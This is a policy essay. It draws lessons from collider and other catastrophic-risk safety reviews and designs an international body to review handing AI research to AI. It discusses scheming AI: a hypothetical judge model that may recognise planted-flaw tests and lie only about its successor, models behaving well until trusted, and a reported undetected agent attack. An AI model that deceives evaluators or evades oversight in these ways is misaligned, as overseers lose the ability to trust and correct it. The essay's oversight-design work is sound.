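In its first report, the Brookhaven panel described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive at the time, a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. The panel later lowered the bound to one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. The CERN team's main bound was one in 50 million, or 120 expected deaths. Kent thought RHIC would clearly not have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

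These figures are upper limits. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and is zero if current physics is right. He argued that the limits alone should not have reassured anyone.

The CERN team had also claimed that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to one in 50 million, so the bound did not rule out a high chance of destroying the Earth during that time.

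British rules on nuclear waste accepted at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people. Kent calculated that the same standard applied to the whole population would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count too. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show that an experiment met the second limit. Kent conceded that the benefits of research might justify a looser one.

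After Kent's criticism, the panel withdrew its reassuring comments and left the question of acceptable risk to others. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to authorise the experiments again on the basis of the revised report. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original report. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before such an experiment was proposed, and to involve experts who had no stake in it.

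### CERN's Large Hadron Collider

CERN's management commissioned two safety reports on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in 2003 and 2008. It called the group that wrote the first report independent. Johnson (2009) points out in *The Black Hole Case* that the second group consisted of five physicists from CERN's own theory division. However, a later version of their report lists one of them at a Moscow institute.

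Critics worried mainly about microscopic black holes, which some theories with extra dimensions of space implied the LHC could make. In 2003 the reviewers relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make such black holes evaporate almost instantly. But nobody had observed it, and by 2008 at least one prominent physicist had questioned it.

In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) considered what would happen if the collider produced black holes that didn't evaporate. They calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth. About 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in the collider's two main detectors over the whole programme, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of that programme about 100,000 times on the Earth alone.

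The difference in speed was a problem here too, because a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay. A charged one made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth.

The reviewers looked to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compact remains of dead stars, because they are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If space-time has seven or more dimensions, a black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth for billions of years. With five or six, it would grow faster, but such black holes would also have destroyed these stars long before they reached the ages that astronomers observe. The detailed calculation, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, relied on eight specific white dwarfs.

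The 2008 group, Ellis and colleagues, still expected black holes to evaporate, and they strengthened the case by adding a second argument in case they did not. Johnson therefore overstates the change in suggesting that the group gave up the earlier argument about evaporation.

The president of the CERN Council, which represents the member states, then requested an independent opinion. According to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, five physicists examined the safety report and the paper by Giddings and Mangano, and the full committee endorsed their opinion. The five had not written either document, but they were only partly independent because their committee also advises CERN on its research programme.

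Johnson shows that the claims became more confident at each stage. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", the safety group found "no conceivable danger", and the committee excluded "any possibility" of danger. The later reviewers had no new evidence to justify the stronger wording. CERN published the documents only after its committee had approved them.

The reviewers could only advise. The Council could presumably have stopped the project, but countries outside CERN had no vote.

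*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises physicists for replacing one safety argument with another whenever advances in theory undermined the first. The physicists may have settled on the conclusion before they had the reasons, or they may have been replacing weak arguments with better ones, as good reviewers should. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if reviewers stated at the start what finding would make them recommend a delay.

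### Why no court ruled on the danger

Opponents of the LHC tried several courts:

| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | An order against CERN | The court dismissed the case because a treaty gives CERN immunity |
| Germany | An order for the German government to use its CERN membership to prevent operation at full power | The lower courts refused, and the Constitutional Court declined to take up the case in 2010 |
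| European Court of Human Rights | An emergency halt | The court refused in a brief email that gave no reasons |
| Hawaii | A US environmental impact statement | The judge found that the US role in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction |

The American judge, Helen Gillmor, took the plaintiffs seriously. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested it belonged in politics. Even if the plaintiffs had won, the law would have required only a pause while officials wrote an environmental study.

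Johnson thinks courts could do better in such cases without deciding who is right about the physics. A judge can ask whether the theory might be defective, and whether the scientists might have made mistakes, believed one another too readily, or had personal or professional reasons to reach a particular answer. Reviewers of an AI developer's safety evidence could ask the same questions, even when they couldn't evaluate the model itself.

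### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe, and let *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report normally gives only P(*X* | *A*).

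Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but readers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and that, if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to about a thousand times what the report claimed.

One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of how often papers contain serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. The argument in the CERN team's paper on strangelets has about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the team reported.

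The safety case for RHIC had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. The case relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the annual risk below one in a trillion.

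NASA's risk estimate for its Cassini probe is another example of misplaced precision. The probe carried plutonium and flew close to the Earth on its way to Saturn. NASA put the chance that a software error would cause an accident during the flyby at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely in August 1999, but a few weeks later NASA lost a different spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

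Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and they conclude that the two risks cancel out. They also recommend adding independent arguments for safety, as Giddings and Mangano did, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail.

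The reported risk of a handoff would probably be much higher than one in a billion, and so would the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it. Suppose a developer reports a risk of 0.1%, but there is a one in five chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then about 2.1%. In the invented figures used earlier, the world should accept at most 1%, so the handoff would be a bad idea even though the developer's report made it look acceptable.

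With a second, equally good and independent argument, the chance that both are flawed would be 4%. If one sound argument is enough to keep the risk at 0.1%, the total risk would fall to about 0.5%. If both arguments came from copies of the same AI model, the second might hardly reduce the risk.

### The atmosphere, Mars samples and mirror life

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Their calculations showed that a runaway reaction was not a realistic possibility. The written analysis dates from 1946, after the test. Kent considers it fairly definitive, although it mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way and recommends further work.

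Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have called off the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a number in the analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high. If the story is true, Compton at least had a limit in mind, but the public could not question it because the project was secret.

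Governments have agreed in advance on some rules for samples from Mars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. Guidelines from COSPAR, an international scientific committee, require scientists to keep Martian samples sealed until they have sterilised them or shown them to be harmless. In 2012 a European expert group proposed keeping the chance of releasing even one tiny unsterilised particle below one in a million.

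COSPAR can't enforce its guidelines, so the government behind a mission has the final say. In the United States, a 1977 presidential directive requires White House approval for experiments that might have large and lasting environmental effects. NASA also invited public comments on its plan to bring samples down in Utah, but other countries had no veto.

Mirror life is a more recent worry. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one of them. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and most of the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria could not attack it, so it might spread widely among people, animals and plants.

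In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells. The group thought building one was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support the goal, but its call is not legally binding. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed which earlier steps to restrict, such as making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

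| Case | Who judged the danger | Who chose them | Main evidence | Who could stop it | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Physicists on the bomb project | The project | Calculations | The project's leaders and the US government | Nothing, because the work was secret |
| RHIC | Four physicists | The laboratory's director | Theory and the Moon's survival | The laboratory and the US government | Write letters, publish criticism and sue |
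| LHC | Two safety groups and a CERN committee | CERN's management, then the Council's president | Theory and the survival of stars | The CERN Council | Publish criticism and sue |
| Mars samples | Space agencies and expert groups | Agencies and scientific bodies | Tests of containment, with no known Martian life to study | The government behind the mission | Comment on some plans |
| Mirror life | 38 scientists | Nobody; they organised themselves | Knowledge of ordinary biology | Funders, laboratories and governments | Join the debate before anyone builds it |

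### Which lessons carry over to a handoff

A reviewer of a handoff would have less evidence than the collider panels had, because there is no natural equivalent to study. The closest substitute is the record of earlier AI models, which has the same weakness as the evidence from fast strangelets on the Moon. Those models may have been harmless because they were less capable or had fewer opportunities to do damage, and a handoff would change both.

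The collider panels could also rely on well-tested theories of matter and gravity, even if they were extending those theories into new territory. Nobody has a comparable theory that predicts which goals a model will acquire in training.

Operators first switch on a collider on a specific day, but the handoff of research to AI may happen gradually. An agreement could set a point for review, for example by requiring a decision before any AI helps approve its successor for use.

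AI also differs from the colliders in how likely disaster is claimed to be. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that people who warn about AI claim probabilities of disaster that are "very far from tiny". They can't easily be accused of letting a one-in-a-billion fear stop all progress. But the higher claimed risk also makes the good record of the collider reviews less reassuring. RHIC and the LHC ran for years without a catastrophe, as almost every physicist had expected. The reviews were probably right, but their record doesn't show that such reviews can catch a real danger.

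Some of the failings in those reviews would matter more for AI. Brookhaven's panel calculated its bounds before anyone had agreed on how small a risk was acceptable, so it could call a bound of one in 10,000 comfortable. Governments could set a risk limit for handoffs before any particular company stands to gain or lose billions of dollars from the decision, and they could choose the reviewers themselves.

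Outside critics need to see the evidence before the decision. Kent and Tegmark found problems because the collider papers were public, but they found them late. If a developer redacts the important parts of its safety case, or the next model arrives within weeks, critics may not be able to help.

A good start does not prove that an experiment is safe. John Ellis, who co-wrote CERN's 2008 report, told colleagues that the way to end the argument was to get the LHC working. Johnson objects that the kind of black hole critics feared could grow inside the Earth for a long time without anyone noticing. Similarly, a misaligned model might behave well for months while people gave it increasing responsibility.

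The lawsuits suggest that governments should decide in advance who has the power to stop a handoff. A multinational AI project modelled on CERN might share CERN's immunity from national courts. If so, its founding treaty would have to give outsiders another way to challenge it.

The mirror life case shows that experts sometimes ask for a halt to their own field's work, even when they have a stake in it. But the 38 scientists were giving up something at least ten years away, whereas frontier developers already use AI for much of their research and compete on how fast their AI improves.

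## How an international body could review a handoff decision

A review of a handoff has to decide whether a developer may rely on an AI's safety verdict that the developer's own staff cannot check. The reviewers would need to know about the handoff in advance, see the evidence, compare it with an agreed limit, and pause the work until they had finished. Several existing and proposed bodies could do part of this, but none of those compared below has power over a handoff.

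### What the available models can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Brookings reports that when they presented the panel's first report in July 2026, they made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The panel's report argues that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it, and this argument applies to any review.

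The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva that month, was open to all 193 UN member states, so it has a better claim to represent the world than any group of rich countries. But it cannot make decisions, and Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, explain that it meets for two days a year, does not negotiate and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. They want it to produce a shared framework for evaluating frontier models, with common risk categories and disclosure thresholds. This would give reviewers common tests but no power to stop anyone who failed them. The Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

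National AI safety institutes have the technical staff that the UN lacks. OpenAI's September proposal would build on institutes in ten countries, including Australia, and on the international network that links them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). OpenAI also wants national institutes to recognise each other's evidence, so Australia's institute could use British test results. But governments could ignore the proposed standards, so Australian officials might learn more about an American handoff than they can today and still have no way to delay it.

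The US-led forum that Sam Altman proposed in July 2026 would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. SiliconANGLE quotes him as writing that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", but says he did not specify how it would enforce its rules. Its one obvious sanction, withholding technology, would put more pressure on countries that depend on American models than on the American companies that make them.

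Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example of successful cooperation. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it can report a breach to the UN Security Council. But national regulators decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run. The IAEA is therefore a good model for counting AI chips but a poor one for reviewing a handoff, which is more like licensing a reactor.

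Aviation is a closer comparison. Dario Amodei has argued for AI rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The European Union's aviation agency does this for many countries, which shows that governments will sometimes accept a binding technical decision from a shared body. This is easier for aircraft because engineers understand them far better than anyone understands frontier AI.

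AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which 22 organisations had signed by late September, comes closest to proposing a body with real power. It calls on governments for a common, independently verified threshold for self-improvement and an independent authority that would make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally. The one-page statement does not specify who would sit on the authority or how much evidence would be enough. More than 27 heads of state and government signed a separate call that week for AI to remain under human control, so a group of countries may be willing to start negotiating.

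| Model | Main function | What it may see | What it may decide | What it may enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses the science | Existing research | What the evidence shows | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Lets governments and others exchange views | What participants bring | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network of national institutes | Agrees on tests and incident reports | What developers and governments share | Technical standards | Nothing, unless a government puts a standard into law |
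| Altman's forum | Sets standards and analyses risks | Unclear | Standards for members | Access to technology |
| Agency like the IAEA | Inspects | Sites and materials covered by its agreements | Whether a state is keeping its commitments | Nothing directly; it reports breaches to the UN Security Council |
| AI Safety Connect's authority | Verifies a threshold and safety requirements | What auditors ask for | Whether a developer meets the requirements | Regulation, by means still to be negotiated |

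The agency in MIRI's draft treaty could ban the research that leads to a handoff, and the body proposed at Venice would set standards for national regulators. Neither would judge whether a particular developer could rely on its AI, so governments that wanted such a review would have to design most of it themselves.

### What triggers a review

Governments could require a review when a model reaches a certain test score, when AI leads a certain share of a developer's research, or when the developer intends to rely on a verdict it can't check. Outsiders can measure the first two more easily, but those triggers would cover a lot of work that people still control. The developer's intention to rely on such a verdict is what matters, but often only the developer will know about it.

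A narrow trigger might win support from people who dislike broader limits. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to policies against the ordinary use of AI to improve AI. It still supports laws worldwide that would stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight.

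To catch a company that drifts into a handoff, the rules could require developers to record who checked each piece of evidence used to approve a new model. The checker would have to be an employee who did not rely on the AI. If no employee could confirm a crucial piece of evidence this way, that would trigger a review.

The trigger also determines the workload. Suppose five developers each clear a new internal model every month and a review takes three months. Reviewing every model would mean 60 cases a year, with 15 open at any time. If the body reviewed only models that depended on an unchecked verdict, and one in six did, it would have ten cases a year, with two or three open at a time. A small body could manage that.

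### What the developer submits

The main document would be a safety case, supported by test results and incident records. OpenAI says evaluators of frontier models increasingly need to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources were available and how they checked the results. For a handoff, the developer should also mark which parts of the evidence an AI produced or interpreted, and submit the results of every test it ran so that it can't report only the favorable ones.

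Reviewers would need to question people as well as read documents. Financial regulators have long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems, according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. An AI developer could likewise name the person responsible for each important judgment.

The developer's incident records would not be enough, because the developer may not know about every incident. According to the same article, OpenAI did not detect its agents' July attack until one of the targets began tracking it. Reviewers should therefore be able to ask cloud providers, victims and other governments what they have seen.

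Requiring more evidence slows the review and puts more secrets at risk of leaking. It also lets a developer overwhelm reviewers with documents, since its AI can write faster than they can read. A sensible rule would limit the safety case to perhaps 100 pages and let reviewers demand the raw data behind any claim in it.

### Who sits, and who appoints them

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. A panel might miss a subtle flaw without any of these experts, but filling it with them would create the same conflict of interest as in the collider reviews. Government appointees would give affected countries a voice, but some would take instructions from their governments.

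Splitting the job between governments and technical reviewers would reduce these problems. Governments would agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable, and the reviewers would judge only whether an application stayed within that limit. National institutes could nominate the reviewers, and the panel for each case could be drawn at random from those with no financial stake in the developer or its rivals. A random draw makes a panel hard to pack but may leave it without the right specialist, so the panel should be able to call in non-voting experts.

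Countries without an institute would need another way to nominate people, perhaps through the UN. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries are outside all existing international initiatives on AI governance.

### The standard of proof

OpenAI hopes that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. This could be hard, as shown by the working group on conditions for recursive self-improvement that Conitzer joined in October 2026. Its leader wanted conditions that were specific, concrete and achievable, but one member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part.

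The others were sceptical too, but continued after assurances that nobody had fixed the result in advance. Over two sessions they listed conditions in a spreadsheet, assuming that several would have to hold at once. The most demanding condition was a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity and the world.

Members disagreed partly about definitions, such as whether a process counted as recursive self-improvement if people still supplied the hardware or approved each step. But Conitzer thinks the deeper reason was that they pictured very different kinds of AI. He compares asking people about the decisions of an AI beyond human understanding to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

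This is a serious problem for any standard of proof, because two careful reviewers could agree about all the test results and still reach opposite verdicts. In this invented example, they even agree on how dangerous each outcome would be:

| Outcome of the handoff | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Probability, first reviewer | Probability, second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger software | 0.1% | 70% | 74% |
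| AI that acts directly in the physical world | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| AI beyond human understanding | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| **Total risk** | | **1.57%** | **0.77%** |

If the limit is 1%, the first reviewer has to refuse and the second has to approve. More tests of the current model might not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what the model's successors will become.

Reviewers could avoid some of this disagreement by approving a narrower handoff, such as one that lets an AI clear only successors that run on an isolated network and are only slightly more capable than itself. If both reviewers concluded from these restrictions that the chance of AI beyond human understanding was just 0.5%, and that stronger software was correspondingly more likely, both would put the total risk at about 0.67% and approve.

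The developer could then come back for more small steps. Ten steps with an independent risk of 0.67% each carry a combined risk of about 6.5%, so the limit would have to apply to the whole series.

Conitzer would probably not be satisfied with this. He thinks the more modest conditions, such as better cybersecurity, are inadequate and that people first need a coherent way to reason about where self-improvement might lead. If he is right, no developer could honestly claim to meet the 1% limit today. The review would amount to a ban, and governments should adopt a ban openly rather than leave technical reviewers to impose one case by case.

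### Time limits and the power to stop

An order President Trump signed in June 2026 offers one possible time limit for a review. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Thirty days may be enough to run standard tests, but reproducing a disputed piece of research could easily take longer.

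The rule for what happens when time runs out matters just as much. A developer could exploit automatic approval by answering questions slowly, and a hostile government could exploit automatic refusal by stalling the review. The clock could stop whenever the developer owed the reviewers an answer. The reviewers could extend the deadline once, if they gave reasons, and would then have to rule on the evidence they had.

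The reviewers could have the power to advise against a handoff, delay it or forbid it. Governments would accept advice most readily, and advice is all that CAISI, the American testing body, could give under OpenAI's June plan. But a developer close to a breakthrough might ignore it. A delay gives everyone else time to respond, and it can be lifted if it proves to be a mistake. A power to forbid protects best against a bad handoff, but it also does the most damage if the reviewers are wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to block the handoff until the developer meets the limit, with a right to reapply.

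Only the developer's own government could enforce an international body's ruling. The United States has shown that it can act. SiliconANGLE reports that in June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to pull two of its newest models, though one was back within weeks. An international ruling could have the same force if American law required the government to carry it out. The Trump administration opposes any such arrangement, so for now an international body could realistically only advise.

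### Appeal and reopening

If the developer alone could appeal, appeals would correct wrongful refusals but never wrongful approvals. Governments that might suffer the consequences, such as Australia's, should be able to appeal too. A new panel could hear the case within a month, and the handoff would wait for its ruling. To keep a single government from holding up every handoff, the rules might require five governments to appeal together.

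Conitzer observes that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure that people clearly anticipated them. An approval should therefore cover only one model, and a serious incident or a newly discovered kind of failure should reopen it. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, since their plans for the next model would depend on the approval.

Reopening a case is useful only if the developer can reverse the handoff. To do so, it would have to keep the previous model and enough staff who can do the research without the new one. If the developer can't show that it could do this, the reviewers should demand stronger evidence before they approve the handoff.

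### A hypothetical application

In this hypothetical case, the United States, China and 30 other countries have created a review body and made its rulings binding in their own laws. Each panel has nine reviewers and 90 days to decide. It may approve a handoff only if the chance that the new model is dangerously misaligned is below 1%. A Californian company wants its current model, Alder, to judge whether a more capable successor, Birch, is safe to use for research.

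1. **Trigger.** The main evidence that Birch is not scheming is Alder's analysis of its inner workings. No employee can reproduce the analysis, so the company notifies the review body. Birch stays on an isolated network and does no research.
2. **Submission.** Ten days later the company sends its safety case, all its test results and its incident records. A draw selects the nine reviewers.
3. **Testing.** The reviewers can't follow Alder's analysis either, so they test Alder. They prepare 40 versions of an older model, plant a hidden goal in 20 of them and ask Alder to judge each one. Alder catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly accuses one of the clean models.
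4. **Assessment.** From other evidence, the reviewers think there is a 10% chance that Birch is misaligned. If Alder misses 5% of flawed models, as in the test, its favourable verdict reduces that chance to about 0.6%, which is below the limit. But 20 flawed models is a small sample. Alder's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 22%, in which case the chance is about 2.5%.
5. **Ruling.** On day 88, the panel votes six to three against relying on Alder for now. Birch may do some research on the isolated network if people approve every training run, and the company may reapply after a bigger test. If Alder judged 300 flawed models without missing any, the reviewers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of flaws like those.

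The three dissenters might reasonably object that 5% is the best estimate and that the company has met the limit. The agreement would need to specify in advance whether reviewers should use the best estimate or a cautious one, because the choice decides the outcome in this case.

### Where the procedure could fail

The company might refuse to show foreign reviewers how Birch works, and the US government might support it. Under the June 2026 order, the process for deciding which models are covered is already classified. The best response is to let reviewers read sensitive material at the company, and to let the company withhold whatever it likes as long as it doesn't use that evidence to justify the handoff. Embedded evaluators could also check some claims for the panel. These measures would not stop a reviewer from spying, and a government that feared spies more than misaligned AI might still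 refuse to take part.

Another weakness is that the review is slow, and Birch could be out of date by day 88. The company could avoid much of the delay by applying earlier. Alder already exists while Birch is in training, so the reviewers could plant their flaws and test Alder's judgment during those months, leaving only the questions about Birch for the end. Waiting would also put the company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to wait on the same terms. Neither measure would solve the problem if a major rival were outside the agreement.

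Governments would be tempted to bargain. China might want its reviewers to refuse Birch just to slow an American company down, and the United States might offer chips to countries whose reviewers were helpful. Choosing reviewers by lot and publishing their technical findings before any government can comment would make this harder. Precedent would also make it harder, because a Chinese reviewer who invented a strict new requirement for Birch would give American reviewers a reason to refuse the next Chinese model.

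The rivals might instead build separate bodies that each approved its own side's handoffs. Brookings reports that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The organization is meant as a platform for cooperation on innovation and has no reason to review handoffs yet, but it could have one if another body refused to approve a handoff.

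The hardest failure to fix is that the reviewers may not understand the system. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards* quotes OpenAI's warning that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". If the company's own experts can't check Alder's verdict, nine outsiders are unlikely to manage it in 90 days.

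They can still check Alder's record, as the panel did with the planted flaws. Drug regulators do something similar when they approve a medicine that works in trials although nobody knows exactly how. But patients in a trial do not know what result the regulator wants, whereas a scheming Alder might recognise the test, report every planted flaw honestly and lie only about Birch. The flaws that people know how to plant may also be unlike the ones that arise naturally in a more capable model.

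An older model that the reviewers trust could give a second opinion, and tight limits on Birch would reduce the damage if both models were wrong. These safeguards are most convincing for a small handoff that the company can reverse. As the gap between the AI and its reviewers grows, the reviewers will have less evidence of their own, until they must either refuse the handoff or take the AI's word themselves.
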